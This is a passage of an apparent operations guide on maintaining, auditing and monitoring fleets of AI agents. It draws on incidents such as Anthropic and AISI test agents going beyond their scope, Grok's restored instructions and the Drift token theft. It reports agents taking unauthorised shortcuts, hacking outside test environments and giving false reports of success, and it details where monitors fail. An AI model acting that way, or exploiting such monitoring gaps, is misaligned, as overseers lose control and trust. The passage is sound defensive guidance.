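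AISI's incident shows the value of monitoring that doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring, which measured network traffic, detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked it sooner. Such monitoring would have needed information about which connections AISI had approved, because AISI permitted internet access and an alarm for any outside connection would have gone off during normal work.

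Anthropic hasn't reported testing its offline monitor with correct, independently measured facts about the environment. Such a test would show whether those facts are enough to outweigh a confident but mistaken explanation from the agent, or whether the monitor has to ignore the explanation.

### The remedies

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had also monitored its internal coding agents more thoroughly than its evaluations, which it generally reviewed by sampling transcripts afterwards. It paused the affected kinds of testing and asked outside testers to adopt new practices:

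- Isolate test environments from the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Before a series of runs, have the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved.
- State in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in and out of scope.
- Give a live monitor the same scope, and have it alert a person and end the run if the agent goes beyond it.

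Anthropic also advises testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the network, but the claim becomes false, and an agent that discovers the connection has no rule about using it. The same change would improve many instruction files. For example, "Do not send payments from this account" is safer than "This is a test account", although the owner still has to check which account the agent is using.

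In two of the incidents, checking at the start that the task was possible would not have been enough. The research model's target worked for 24 hours before shutting down, and the early Opus 4.6 disabled its own target during the run. Agents also need a permitted way to stop. When Anthropic gave the research model a command for ending an impossible task and promised no penalty, the model gave up in every re-run within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

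Anthropic's checks found other errors in its own test environments. Models had used several misconfigurations, though none led to a break-in outside the environment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents.

### Outside review

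After its incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had produced no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently. METR would have access to transcripts from outside the incident period and could speak to employees, who had permission to share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic was also giving METR researchers the same access to internal systems as employees for safety reviews. METR does not appear to have published findings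 from the incident investigation by early December.

METR did publish a related review on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on that report, and they agreed to do it before Anthropic announced the wider access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. Reviewers who work only from a company's report can find weak arguments in it, but they can't discover that it leaves out a set of transcripts. METR could discover such an omission in the incident investigation, because the terms let it examine records that Anthropic had not selected as evidence of an incident.

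## Changing, rebuilding and retiring an agent's setup

Correcting a stale rule changes an agent's setup, and a careless change can leave some agents on the old version or bring back a rule the team had dropped. People who run many servers have dealt with this problem for decades, and some of their methods for handling configuration drift also work for agents.

### Three ways to handle a hand-edited rule

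Suppose the approved instruction file for the online shop's refund agent limits refunds to $50. During a busy sale, a manager opens the file on the agent's computer, changes the limit to $100 and forgets about it. Traugott and Brown (2002), in *Why Order Matters*, divide ways of managing computers into three kinds, which would treat this edit differently:

| Approach | What happens to the $100 limit | Main weakness |
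|---|---|---|
| Divergence | It stays, but a replacement agent built from the approved file has a $50 limit | Nobody knows which limit applies where |
| Convergence | A program compares the file with the approved copy every hour and restores $50 | The program ignores anything it doesn't manage, such as a note in memory that the limit is $100 |
| Congruence | The owner finds out how the edit happened, then rebuilds the whole agent from a complete definition | The rebuild can destroy memories and evidence |

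Changing live machines by hand usually makes them diverge. Traugott and Brown suggest asking how staff change a live machine, how the same change gets into the build for new machines, and how it reaches machines that were off at the time. If the answers differ, the machines are probably diverging. An agent that runs only once a month can miss a change just as a machine that was off can.

Convergence comes from Mark Burgess's work on cfengine, a program that maintains computers automatically. In *Computer Immunology*, Burgess (1998) argued that people could not keep tending computers at every stage, and that computers would need to heal themselves as living things do. In *Configurable immunity for evolving human–computer systems*, Burgess (2004) describes how cfengine repeats simple corrections until a machine reaches the state its policy requires. If the refund limit is already $50, another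 correction changes nothing. The program can reverse the manager's edit even if nobody notices it, but it corrects only what somebody has told it to manage. Traugott and Brown add that an administrator can't tell when convergence is complete, because unmanaged files may still differ.

Congruence requires a definition of everything on the machine except users' data and logs. Any departure from the definition means that code, procedures or security failed. Because nobody can be sure what else changed, Traugott and Brown advise fixing the cause and rebuilding the machine. To test for congruence, they ask how the team would rebuild its oldest and most complex machine. If software could do it unattended in about an hour, restoring only users' data from backups, the team has probably achieved congruence.

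Traugott and Brown also predict that the cheapest way to keep two machines identical is to make the same changes in the same order. Burgess, in *3 Myths and 3 Challenges*, calls ordered control a myth and says it is fragile because it depends on the starting point instead of the goal. Each side had built a tool for its own approach. Traugott and Brown support their approach with experience, theory and a calculated cost curve, but not a side-by-side trial.

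Burgess's view mostly fits an agent's text files, since two files with the same final wording have the same effect however people edited them. But order matters when one change affects the software that carries out the next. If a new `AGENTS.md` refers to a refund tool that comes with the next harness release, the harness upgrade must come first. Traugott and Brown recommend update software that stops at the first error, so if the harness upgrade failed, the old file would stay in place.

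### Why identical files are not enough

Traugott and Brown define congruence by what is on the disk because people can fully describe a disk but not behaviour. The disk is a less useful guide to an agent because the model usually runs on a provider's servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes infrastructure bugs that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's responses between August and early September 2025, which a customer could not have detected by comparing instruction files.

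The choice of model matters even more. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 648 tasks and tools. Each task had a permitted route and a tempting shortcut that exceeded the agent's authority. The models took unauthorised actions in 3% to 61% of runs, although the model with the lowest rate completed only 27% of its tasks. These rates don't predict ordinary behaviour, because the researchers kept only tasks whose shortcuts had already tempted at least one of two test models.

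An agent's definition therefore needs to include the exact model and harness versions as well as the files. Traugott and Brown found that machines built without fixed software versions often couldn't be rebuilt a few weeks later, because the public packages had changed. An agent whose definition names only the "latest" model has the same problem. Even with fixed versions, a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the owner also has to compare behaviour.

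### Releasing a change in stages

Suppose the shop decides to raise the refund limit to $100 for all 20 of its refund agents. A careful release has six steps:

1. The owner edits the approved copy under version control and records the reason. The edit covers every place that contains the limit, including the instruction file, the refund tool and the monitor's settings.
2. A second person reviews the changed lines, as for an identity file.
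3. The owner tests a copy of the agent with dummy refunds of $50, $100 and $101, both in a new session and in one resumed after a long pause.
4. The owner releases the change to 2 of the 20 agents.
5. For the next few days, the owner compares those two with the other 18, looking at refund amounts, tool errors, questions to staff and alerts from the monitor.
6. If the results are acceptable, the owner extends the change and confirms that all 20 agents have loaded it. Otherwise, the two agents go back to the previous version.

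AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends much the same process and sells tools for it. Its *AGENTREL08-BP01 Establish consistent configuration management practices* advises releasing routine changes to a small percentage of agents first and rolling them back automatically if errors appear. It reserves immediate release for emergencies in which the current setup is already causing failures. The guidance includes no measurements of how well this works.

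A short trial on two agents will reveal only large or frequent faults. If the change raised the share of faulty refunds from 2% to 5%, the owner would need about 600 refunds in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Two agents that each handle 50 refunds a day would need six days to process that many. Both groups should also handle similar work, because a difference between agents handling clothing and agents handling electronics could be due to the products instead of the rule.

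### The server that Knight Capital missed

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, released new trading software in stages in 2012 and still lost more than $460 million in one morning. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened, though Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The software involved no AI agents.

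Knight had stopped using a feature called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the function that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and didn't retest the old code. The new software reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight meant to delete Power Peg during the release, which began on 27 July 2012, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody else checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

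On 1 August, starting at about 8:01 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then began sending orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

While looking for the cause, Knight removed the new software from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse because it returned those servers to the old code, which included Power Peg, while incoming orders still carried the setting that activated it.

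An agent's owner could make the same mistake. Suppose the refund agent's old instruction file uses cents, and the new file and tool both use dollars. If the owner rolls back only the file, the agent will enter 5,000 for a $50 refund, and the tool will treat it as $5,000. The owner needs to roll back the files, tools and harness together, to a version that was tested as a whole. The owner also needs a way to stop the agents while working out what to roll back.

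The SEC found that a simple second check of the release could have caught the missed server and prevented the loss. Confirming that all 20 refund agents have loaded the new limit serves the same purpose. The SEC also found that Knight had responded too narrowly to an earlier failure. In October 2011 a trading desk had accidentally used data from a weekend test to generate live prices, losing nearly $7.5 million. Knight added safeguards for that system but did not look broadly at how to prevent erroneous orders, and it had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

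### The old instructions that returned to Grok

Deleting an outdated instruction from the current prompt isn't enough if other software can put it back. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began posting extremist replies. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to code upstream of the bot had added deprecated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

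According to xAI, some of the instructions told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct" and to match the tone of the post it was answering. xAI tested the lines separately to find which ones had caused the behaviour. It normally evaluated models and prompts before release, but this change entered through the code that assembled the prompt.

If xAI's account is right, a tool that compared only the stored prompt with its approved version could have missed the problem. The comparison has to use the complete text the harness is about to send to the model. xAI later removed the deprecated code and said it would publish Grok's new system prompt. Outsiders can use the published prompt to follow changes to it, but they can't see what other code adds unless xAI also publishes the assembled text.

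### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026 users of Claude Code complained that its work had worsened. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| A bug that repeatedly cleared the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
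| An instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

None of these changes required an edit to a user's own `CLAUDE.md`. They affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a vague and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation. Neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

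The bug had passed human and software reviews and several kinds of automated test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, so finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. A long-lived agent that waits between tasks is much more likely to trigger this bug than a test that starts a new session and finishes in minutes. The refund agent's test should therefore include a resumed session.

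The instruction about length had also passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. A drop of this size is hard to see in daily work. If an agent's success rate fell from 80% to 77%, its owner would need to run about 2,900 tasks with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Running the same tasks on both versions could reduce that number.

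Anthropic says it will now run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and will add a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might lower quality. It also says more staff will use the exact version that customers receive. Owners can make their own upgrades gradual by upgrading a few agents before the rest, if the harness lets them delay an upgrade. This won't protect them from a change on the provider's servers, but differences between upgraded and older agents can help locate the cause of a problem.

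### Checking for changes nobody planned

Release procedures don't catch an edit like the manager's, because the edit never went through them. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* recommends recording each environment's setup on a schedule, comparing the records and raising an alert about any difference that no approved change explains. People usually build an agent in a development environment, test it in staging and use it for real work in production. Scheduled comparisons can reveal small differences that have accumulated over months.

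According to AWS, a difference that persists usually means a release reached only some agents or somebody forgot a manual override. Knight's eighth server missed a release, and the $100 limit was a forgotten override. To find both kinds, the comparison should cover the assembled prompt, tools, permissions, model and harness versions, and settings such as reasoning effort. Some differences are deliberate. For example, a test agent shouldn't have the key to the live payment account. The owner has to list these exceptions, or staff will learn to ignore the alerts.

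AWS also recommends correcting unauthorised changes automatically. This is sensible for a setting with one clearly correct value, such as whether logging is on, but it can do harm when applied to instructions. If staff changed an agent's file by hand because the approved version contained an outdated bank account, automatic correction would restore the old account. It is safer to save a copy of the changed file, pause any risky actions and ask the owner which version is right.

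### Repairing or rebuilding

Repairing an agent in place keeps what it has learned and takes little time. It suits a known fault with a known cause, such as one wrong path in an instruction file. But the owner corrects only the faults somebody has found, so restoring the $50 refund limit would leave in place any notes the agent had saved about $100 refunds.

Rebuilding from the approved definition also removes faults that nobody has found, unless they are in the definition itself. It makes more sense after suspected tampering, or when there are many differences that nobody can explain. But a rebuild can undo a useful, unrecorded repair that somebody made by hand.

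Traugott and Brown could rebuild a server and restore users' data separately because the two were fairly easy to tell apart. An agent's memory is harder to classify. A note that a customer prefers email is data, but a note that "refunds up to $100 are fine" works as an instruction. Restoring all the memories may bring back the fault, and discarding them all may make the agent worse at its job.

Before rebuilding, the owner should therefore save a complete copy somewhere the agent can't write to. The copy should include the changed files, memories, session records, compaction summaries and logs, with their dates and fingerprints. An investigator may need them to learn who changed the limit and which refunds followed. After rebuilding, the owner can import useful notes in small batches, leaving out any that grant permission or have no known source, and repeat the tests after each batch.

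A rebuilt agent can also repeat unfinished work. If the old agent drafted a refund but did not record it, the rebuilt agent might draft it again. Before the rebuilt agent starts, somebody should compare its list of open tasks with the payment system.

A rebuild is worth rehearsing on a copy while the original still works. If the copy fails because it lacks a script or a setting, the definition is incomplete, and the owner can find the missing part on the original.

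### Retiring an agent

An agent that has stopped working can still have a valid key. To retire the refund agent, its owner should:

1. Stop its scheduled tasks and running sessions, and hand unfinished refunds to a person or another agent.
2. Revoke each credential at the service that issued it. Deleting the agent's copy of a key doesn't affect other copies.
3. Move the logs, and any memories needed as evidence, to protected storage.
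4. Remove the agent's memories and skills from places where other agents could load them.
5. Mark it as retired in the inventory, keeping the old entry for auditors.
6. Try the old credentials from a safe test account and confirm that every service refuses them.

If somebody may be misusing the agent, revoking its credentials comes first, even if this interrupts a task.

The theft of access tokens in August 2025 shows why the second step matters. Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites, could connect to its customers' Salesforce records. Each connection used an OAuth token, a credential that lets one application use another without a password. Salesloft said, as reported by CyberScoop, that attackers got into Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens.

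In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that the attackers exported large amounts of data from 8 August until at least 18 August, then searched it for passwords and keys. The attack didn't depend on a flaw in Salesforce itself. Google's investigators told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

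On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. In an alert that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention the stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). On 28 August the investigators confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read messages in a few accounts. They then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised. Someone retiring an agent should likewise revoke all its connections, including those that seem unrelated to its main job.

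At least one victim had apparently already stopped using the product. SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* describes the company as a former customer of Salesloft and Drift, yet SpyCloud still had to disconnect a token linking Drift to its Salesforce data. SpyCloud doesn't say when it stopped being a customer, so it isn't clear how long the token had remained active after it was no longer needed. Revoking the token when the service ended would have prevented this route into SpyCloud's records.

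Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, argues that the real weakness was how long the tokens stayed valid, and recommends credentials that expire when a task ends. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells software for managing such access. Expiry would help with forgotten connections like SpyCloud's, but most customers presumably still wanted Drift to work and so needed live connections. Salesloft also had to revoke refresh tokens, which an application uses to obtain new access tokens. If attackers steal both, making only the access token short-lived may not keep them out.

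Stolen records can also contain keys to other systems. Cloudflare searched its compromised data, found 104 of its API tokens, and replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them. Before retiring an agent, the owner should search its notes, conversations and support tickets for keys that people pasted in, and revoke those too.

The attackers deleted records of their search jobs, but the Salesforce logs were unaffected, so victims could still check them for signs of theft. A copy of an agent's logs also needs to be kept outside its workspace. Otherwise, an attacker or a well-meaning administrator who deletes the workspace will delete the evidence too.

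Sometimes only part of an agent's job ends. If the refund agent no longer changes delivery addresses, the owner should remove the address tool and its permission as well as the instruction. Deleting a line from `AGENTS.md` leaves the agent's access in place, and Cao and colleagues' results suggest that an agent may use access it doesn't need if that access looks helpful.

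## Auditing the agents and testing their monitors

Suppose the online shop has grown to 100 long-lived agents. Twenty handle refunds, and the other 80 do lower-risk work such as summarising reviews. An audit has to compare the setup the shop approved with the one that is running, and compare both with the business as it is now. It also has to test the monitors, because months without an alert are weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

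### One audit, in order

The auditor first needs an approved version of each agent's full configuration. AWS warns that if approved settings exist only in a wiki or in someone's command history, a comparison tool has nothing to compare against. If the organization has no approved version, its first audit should produce one for the agents' owners to review and sign.

| Step | Which agents | What the auditor compares | What counts as a failure |
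|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | All 100 | The registry with API logs, bills and staff records | A running agent with no entry; an owner who has left |
| 2. Running setup | All 100 | Assembled prompt, model, harness, tools and keys with the approved versions | A difference that no approved change explains |
| 3. Fit with the business | All 20 refund agents, 24 of the others | Instructions, memories and permissions with current code, policies and staff | A stale item that could change an action |
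| 4. Monitoring | All 100 for coverage; a selection for seeded tests | Sessions run with sessions received; planted problems with alerts | Unexplained missing sessions; a planted problem that raises no alert |
| 5. Evaluations | Every test the shop relies on | A known correct answer with the score it receives | A correct answer that fails; a test of a setup no longer in use |
| 6. Stored state | Copies of five refund agents | Behaviour before and after a deletion or a withdrawn permission | A deleted fact that reappears; a withdrawn permission that still works |

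The numbers from step 1 also give a rough estimate of how many agents are on neither list. Software can do most of step 2, so there is no reason to sample. Step 3 is to look for stale items in the approved version itself, which takes a person's time.

The 24 agents in step 3 should be chosen at random from the 80. If 8 of the 80 had a serious stale item, a random 24 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only 2 had one, the sample would miss both about half the time. Therefore, when the auditor finds a fault in the sample, such as a note with an old refund limit, somebody should search all 100 agents for the same fault.

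Each agent's owner signs a statement that its purpose and permissions are right, and whoever runs the monitor signs the coverage count and the test results. The auditor, who should not have built the agents or the monitor, signs the findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies under outside review make a named senior employee formally accountable for the response. The shop can likewise have one manager sign the list of unrepaired failures, with a deadline for each.

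### Why a quiet monitor proves little

A monitor that sends no alerts may be receiving no data, for example because it reads logs from a folder that the harness stopped using after an upgrade. A common safeguard is a heartbeat, a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) describes a management system that displays when the software running each agent last reported. But a heartbeat shows only that a program reported recently, and a monitor reading an empty folder could still send one. Judging whether a control worked requires records of the action itself.

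An alarm for missing data can compare the number of sessions each agent ran with the number received each day. A simpler alarm that goes off after a day without data would sound constantly for an agent that runs once a quarter, and would miss a refund agent that had lost half its sessions. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) proposes a format for status reports in which monitors also report their own condition. The software coordinating the agents should treat a gap in monitoring as an event in its own right, for example by restricting the affected agents until monitoring resumes.

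A monitor can also receive every session and look for the wrong thing. Suppose one of its rules flags any call to `send_refund` above $100, and a new harness release renames the tool `payments_refund`. The session counts still match, but the rule never applies again. At each release, the shop should compare the tool names in the monitor's rules with the tools its agents have. The monitor should raise an alert for any unknown tool. Counting the calls each rule examines also helps, since a fall from 300 a day to none is easy to spot.

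Running old transcripts through the monitor wouldn't reveal the renamed tool, because the transcripts contain the old name. Old transcripts are more useful for testing changes to the monitor's filters. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that it occasionally updates filters without evaluating how many problems the new versions catch. Running each new version on a fixed set of transcripts with known problems would measure this.

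The third fault affects monitors that learn what normal behaviour looks like and flag departures from it. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) fitted such a monitor to healthy runs of one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, then used it on another, Llama 3.1 8B, with matching tasks and tools. The monitor rated a failed run as more abnormal than a healthy one only 53% of the time, where chance is 50%, and raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After Dubey refitted it to the new model, it ranked the runs correctly 89% of the time.

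If staff respond to that monitor's false alarms by raising the threshold, the alarms will stop but its accuracy will still be close to chance, and the failure will be harder to notice. The shop should collect a fresh baseline after each change of model, and a person should confirm that the runs in it are healthy, or the monitor will learn to treat a new fault as normal. Fitting Dubey's monitor took under two seconds, so most of the work is in collecting and checking the runs.

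Some checks need no baseline. One of Dubey's programs uses the tool results an agent received to recalculate the total the agent reports. It caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms on 63 healthy runs, while the learned monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17%. The program also worked unchanged on the second model. For the refund agents, a similar program could compare each refund with the order it belongs to.

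### What sixty seeded tests can show

A seeded test of the refund monitor might be a $400 refund to a dummy customer, sent through the real tool to an account where no money moves. The people who handle alerts shouldn't know when to expect the test, but somebody must be able to call off their response. The test succeeds only if the alert reaches the right person in time, because a later filter may discard the monitor's alert.

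If the monitor catches all of n independent tests, the highest miss rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Tests, with no misses | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Sixty tests with no misses put the miss rate below about 5%, and a single miss raises that limit to 7.7%. The shop would learn little more from sixty copies of the same refund than from one, because the monitor would probably treat them all alike.

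The limit applies only to problems like those planted. Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge of agents' work. It caught every case in which an agent had drifted from its goal but only 18% of those in which false content had entered the agent's context. A team that planted only goal drift would conclude that the judge was nearly perfect. Dividing 60 tests evenly among six kinds of problem is a broader check but leaves only 10 tests for each kind, with an upper limit of 26%. It makes sense to run more tests on the kinds that could do the most damage. Some tests should include a confident but false explanation from the agent, since monitors can accept an agent's account of its work.

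The judge caught 55% of problems across all kinds. An earlier calculation had assumed 90%. With the measured rates, the share of failures the combined system detected fell from 82% to 43%. An auditor should ask whether a monitor's stated catch rate came from a test or from a planning document.

Catching a problem also depends on receiving it. If problems are equally common in the activity the monitor sees and the activity it doesn't, then:

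share of all problems caught = coverage × catch rate

If problems are spread evenly across activity, a monitor that receives 95% of activity and catches 90% of the problems in it catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of all problems. If the unseen 5% of activity contains 20% of the problems, it catches only 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%. Even if the monitor passed all 60 of 60 tests, its true catch rate could still be as low as 95.1% (at 95% confidence), so with 95% coverage the tests would support a claim of only about 90% overall.

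Monitoring coverage can vary widely within one company. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimate that 99.2% of OpenAI's internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring. For agents that used strong models through the Responses API instead, METR estimated roughly 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty. At 75% coverage, a monitor that catches 90% of problems in the traffic it covers would catch 67.5% of all problems.

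The most serious case can also occur in the part that isn't monitored. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal security tests. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on those tests. OpenAI had earlier said that less than 0.1% of its traffic was unmonitored, and it has since extended monitoring to more of its training and testing.

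### How evaluations go out of date

The shop also uses evaluations, which are sets of tasks with a method of scoring them, to decide whether an agent is fit for its job. These can rot too. Suppose one question in a test is how long customers have to return a coat, and the expected answer is "30 days", but the shop has since changed the limit to 14. An agent with a stale instruction file will pass while one with the current policy fails.

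The best evidence on how often this happens comes from public benchmarks whose maintainers check them. Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives agents 89 command-line tasks. Before release, the tasks went through human and model review and deliberate attempts to cheat, yet within months more than 50 defect reports from users were open. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks (31%). In 12 of those 28 (13% of the benchmark), something outside the task, such as a software package, public service or web page, had changed since release.

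The 13% is the better measure of rot, because many of the other faults had been there from the start. In one task, the scoring program required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions didn't mention. Such faults can stay hidden until a more capable agent finds a correct solution the designers didn't expect.

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on the original and repaired versions. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points and rankings by up to three places, although the overall order stayed much the same. A company could have used the original fairly safely to rule out weak agents, but if it was choosing between two close rivals, it could have picked a different one using the repaired version.

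Tasks on live websites are more exposed to change. *WebFovea* (2026) reports that in 13 of 100 such tasks the stored answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition, and recommends saving a dated screenshot with each answer. The researchers couldn't reach another 16 sites from their network. To avoid the problem, *cua-speedrun* (2026) kept only tasks that three reviewers agreed did not need a live public service, which removed 74 of the 369 tasks (20%) in the benchmark OSWorld. The removed tasks weren't necessarily broken. Removing them makes scores more stable, but the remaining tasks can't be used to test how an agent copes when a public site changes.

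*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested six agents on websites with small changes that blocked the usual way of completing a task but left another way open. The agents' success rates fell by 18 to 28 percentage points. Depending on the agent, 54% to 85% of the runs it declared finished on the changed sites had failed. An ordinary redesign would probably do less damage, because the researchers chose changes that blocked the usual route. Still, passing a test on last year's version of a supplier's website is weak evidence that an agent can use this year's, and the agent's own report of success can't replace a new test.

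An accurate evaluation can also stop applying when the company changes what it runs. In Buchanan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in the Codex harness than in another harness, Terminus-2, under the standard time limits. Most of the gap disappeared when both had up to 32 times as long. A score therefore applies only to the combination of model, harness and time limit tested, and the company should repeat the test if any of them changes.

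### Keeping evaluations usable

Many benchmark tasks come with a reference solution that should pass. Rerunning these solutions is a cheap way to find tasks that have broken, and more dependable than asking a model. When Buchanan and colleagues had several low-cost models audit the tasks, the models agreed only weakly on which had drifted, scoring 0.21 to 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The full audit process, which used models to collect evidence and propose repairs, flagged 71% of the tasks that maintainers eventually repaired, and 57% of its flags were for those tasks. Because the process had helped choose the repairs, these figures may overstate its accuracy.

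Rerunning a reference solution would not catch the outdated return policy, because the stored answer of "30 days" would still match itself. Somebody has to compare stored answers with their sources. The maintainers of the benchmark in *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) have committed to periodically checking 23 web addresses and the answers to 20 tasks by hand. They will switch to automatic checks once these consistently give the same results.

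An auditor should also confirm that each test ran, since a test command can find no tests and still appear to succeed. A broken task can cause the opposite error by counting against the agent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes seven recorded failures (4.7%) to broken tasks, including some that led to search engines that no longer worked.

Repairing a test can make old and new scores impossible to compare. WebVoyager's creators have not actively maintained its set of tasks on live websites, so other teams made their own repairs. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) describes one team that excluded 55 tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult. Another changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) avoids this problem by putting every correction in a new release, with fixed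 versions of the tasks, code and websites, and comparing scores only within a release. When the shop corrects a test, it should also save the old version and run its current agents on the new one, so that the next comparison has a fair starting point.

### The Always-On Evaluation Protocol

Testing an agent's answers reveals little about whether it handles deletions and withdrawn permissions correctly. Ding and colleagues propose the Always-On Evaluation Protocol, which scores changes to stored state and recovery from them. In one of their examples, a user saves a billing detail, the system restarts and receives the same message again, a collaborator proposes a different value, and the owner asks for the detail to be deleted. The system would pass a recall test if its final answer was right, but it would fail the protocol if the deleted detail survived in a summary or if it allowed one of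 the changes under a lapsed permission.

A test works as follows:

1. The tester sends the system a series of events, one at a time. Each records its source, how far to trust that source, which version of the permissions applied, and which earlier events it replaces or contradicts.
2. The tester asks neutral questions that name the people and items involved but don't reveal the expected answers.
3. A program works out the system's state from its replies and checks it against fixed rules. It doesn't accept the system's own claim to have behaved correctly, and no model acts as judge.

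The protocol scores duties, such as recording a deletion or reporting a conflict, separately from prohibitions, such as not revealing a deleted value. A system that remembers nothing can't reveal a deleted value, so a combined score would give it credit for that even if it failed all its duties. Similarly, an auditor shouldn't judge a monitor only by its false alarms, because a monitor that is switched off raises none.

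The pilot ran seven systems through nine situations, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B reading the stored text for the five ordinary memory systems:

| System | Duties met, of 15 | Prohibitions kept, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| A program written to follow the protocol's rules | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Three systems that store the full text of events | 7 each | 40 each |
| A system that stores extracted facts | 4 | 38 |
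| Mem0, a memory package, in one local setup | 3 | 36 |

The three full-text systems searched their records in different ways but failed at the same duties, so better search would probably not have helped. They could usually tell that a value had been deleted but didn't keep track of current permissions, unresolved conflicts or actions to reverse. Extracting facts made performance worse, apparently because it discarded details such as links to deletions. In one situation, the Mem0 setup revealed a deleted billing address.

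The perfect score shows only that a system can pass, because the researchers wrote both the nine situations and the program, which they designed to follow the rules they were testing. Three other models of 3 to 8 billion parameters did no better than Qwen2.5-7B when given all the events at once, but much larger models might infer more from the same text. Ding and colleagues didn't add the missing fields to an ordinary memory system and repeat the test, so it is unclear whether the fields alone would close the gap.

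The pilot also doesn't show how long recovery takes, what it costs, or whether it works after the permission behind the original action has lapsed, which an owner might most want to know. It doesn't cover long periods of use, or test at any scale whether an agent respects a deletion when it isn't asked about it directly.

The shop can still use the method for step 6. On a copy of a refund agent, the auditor saves a dummy address, lets the agent summarise its notes, deletes the address and then asks where to send a parcel. The auditor also withdraws permission for refunds above $50 and requests one for $80. The refund test should use the real permission system with a dummy account, so that it checks whether the system blocks the refund as well as what the agent remembers.

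### What should trigger an early repeat

Audit findings go out of date too. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment for AI companies, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes. The shop could run the automatic comparisons daily and the full audit every quarter. Some changes shouldn't wait that long:

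| Change | What to repeat at once |
|---|---|
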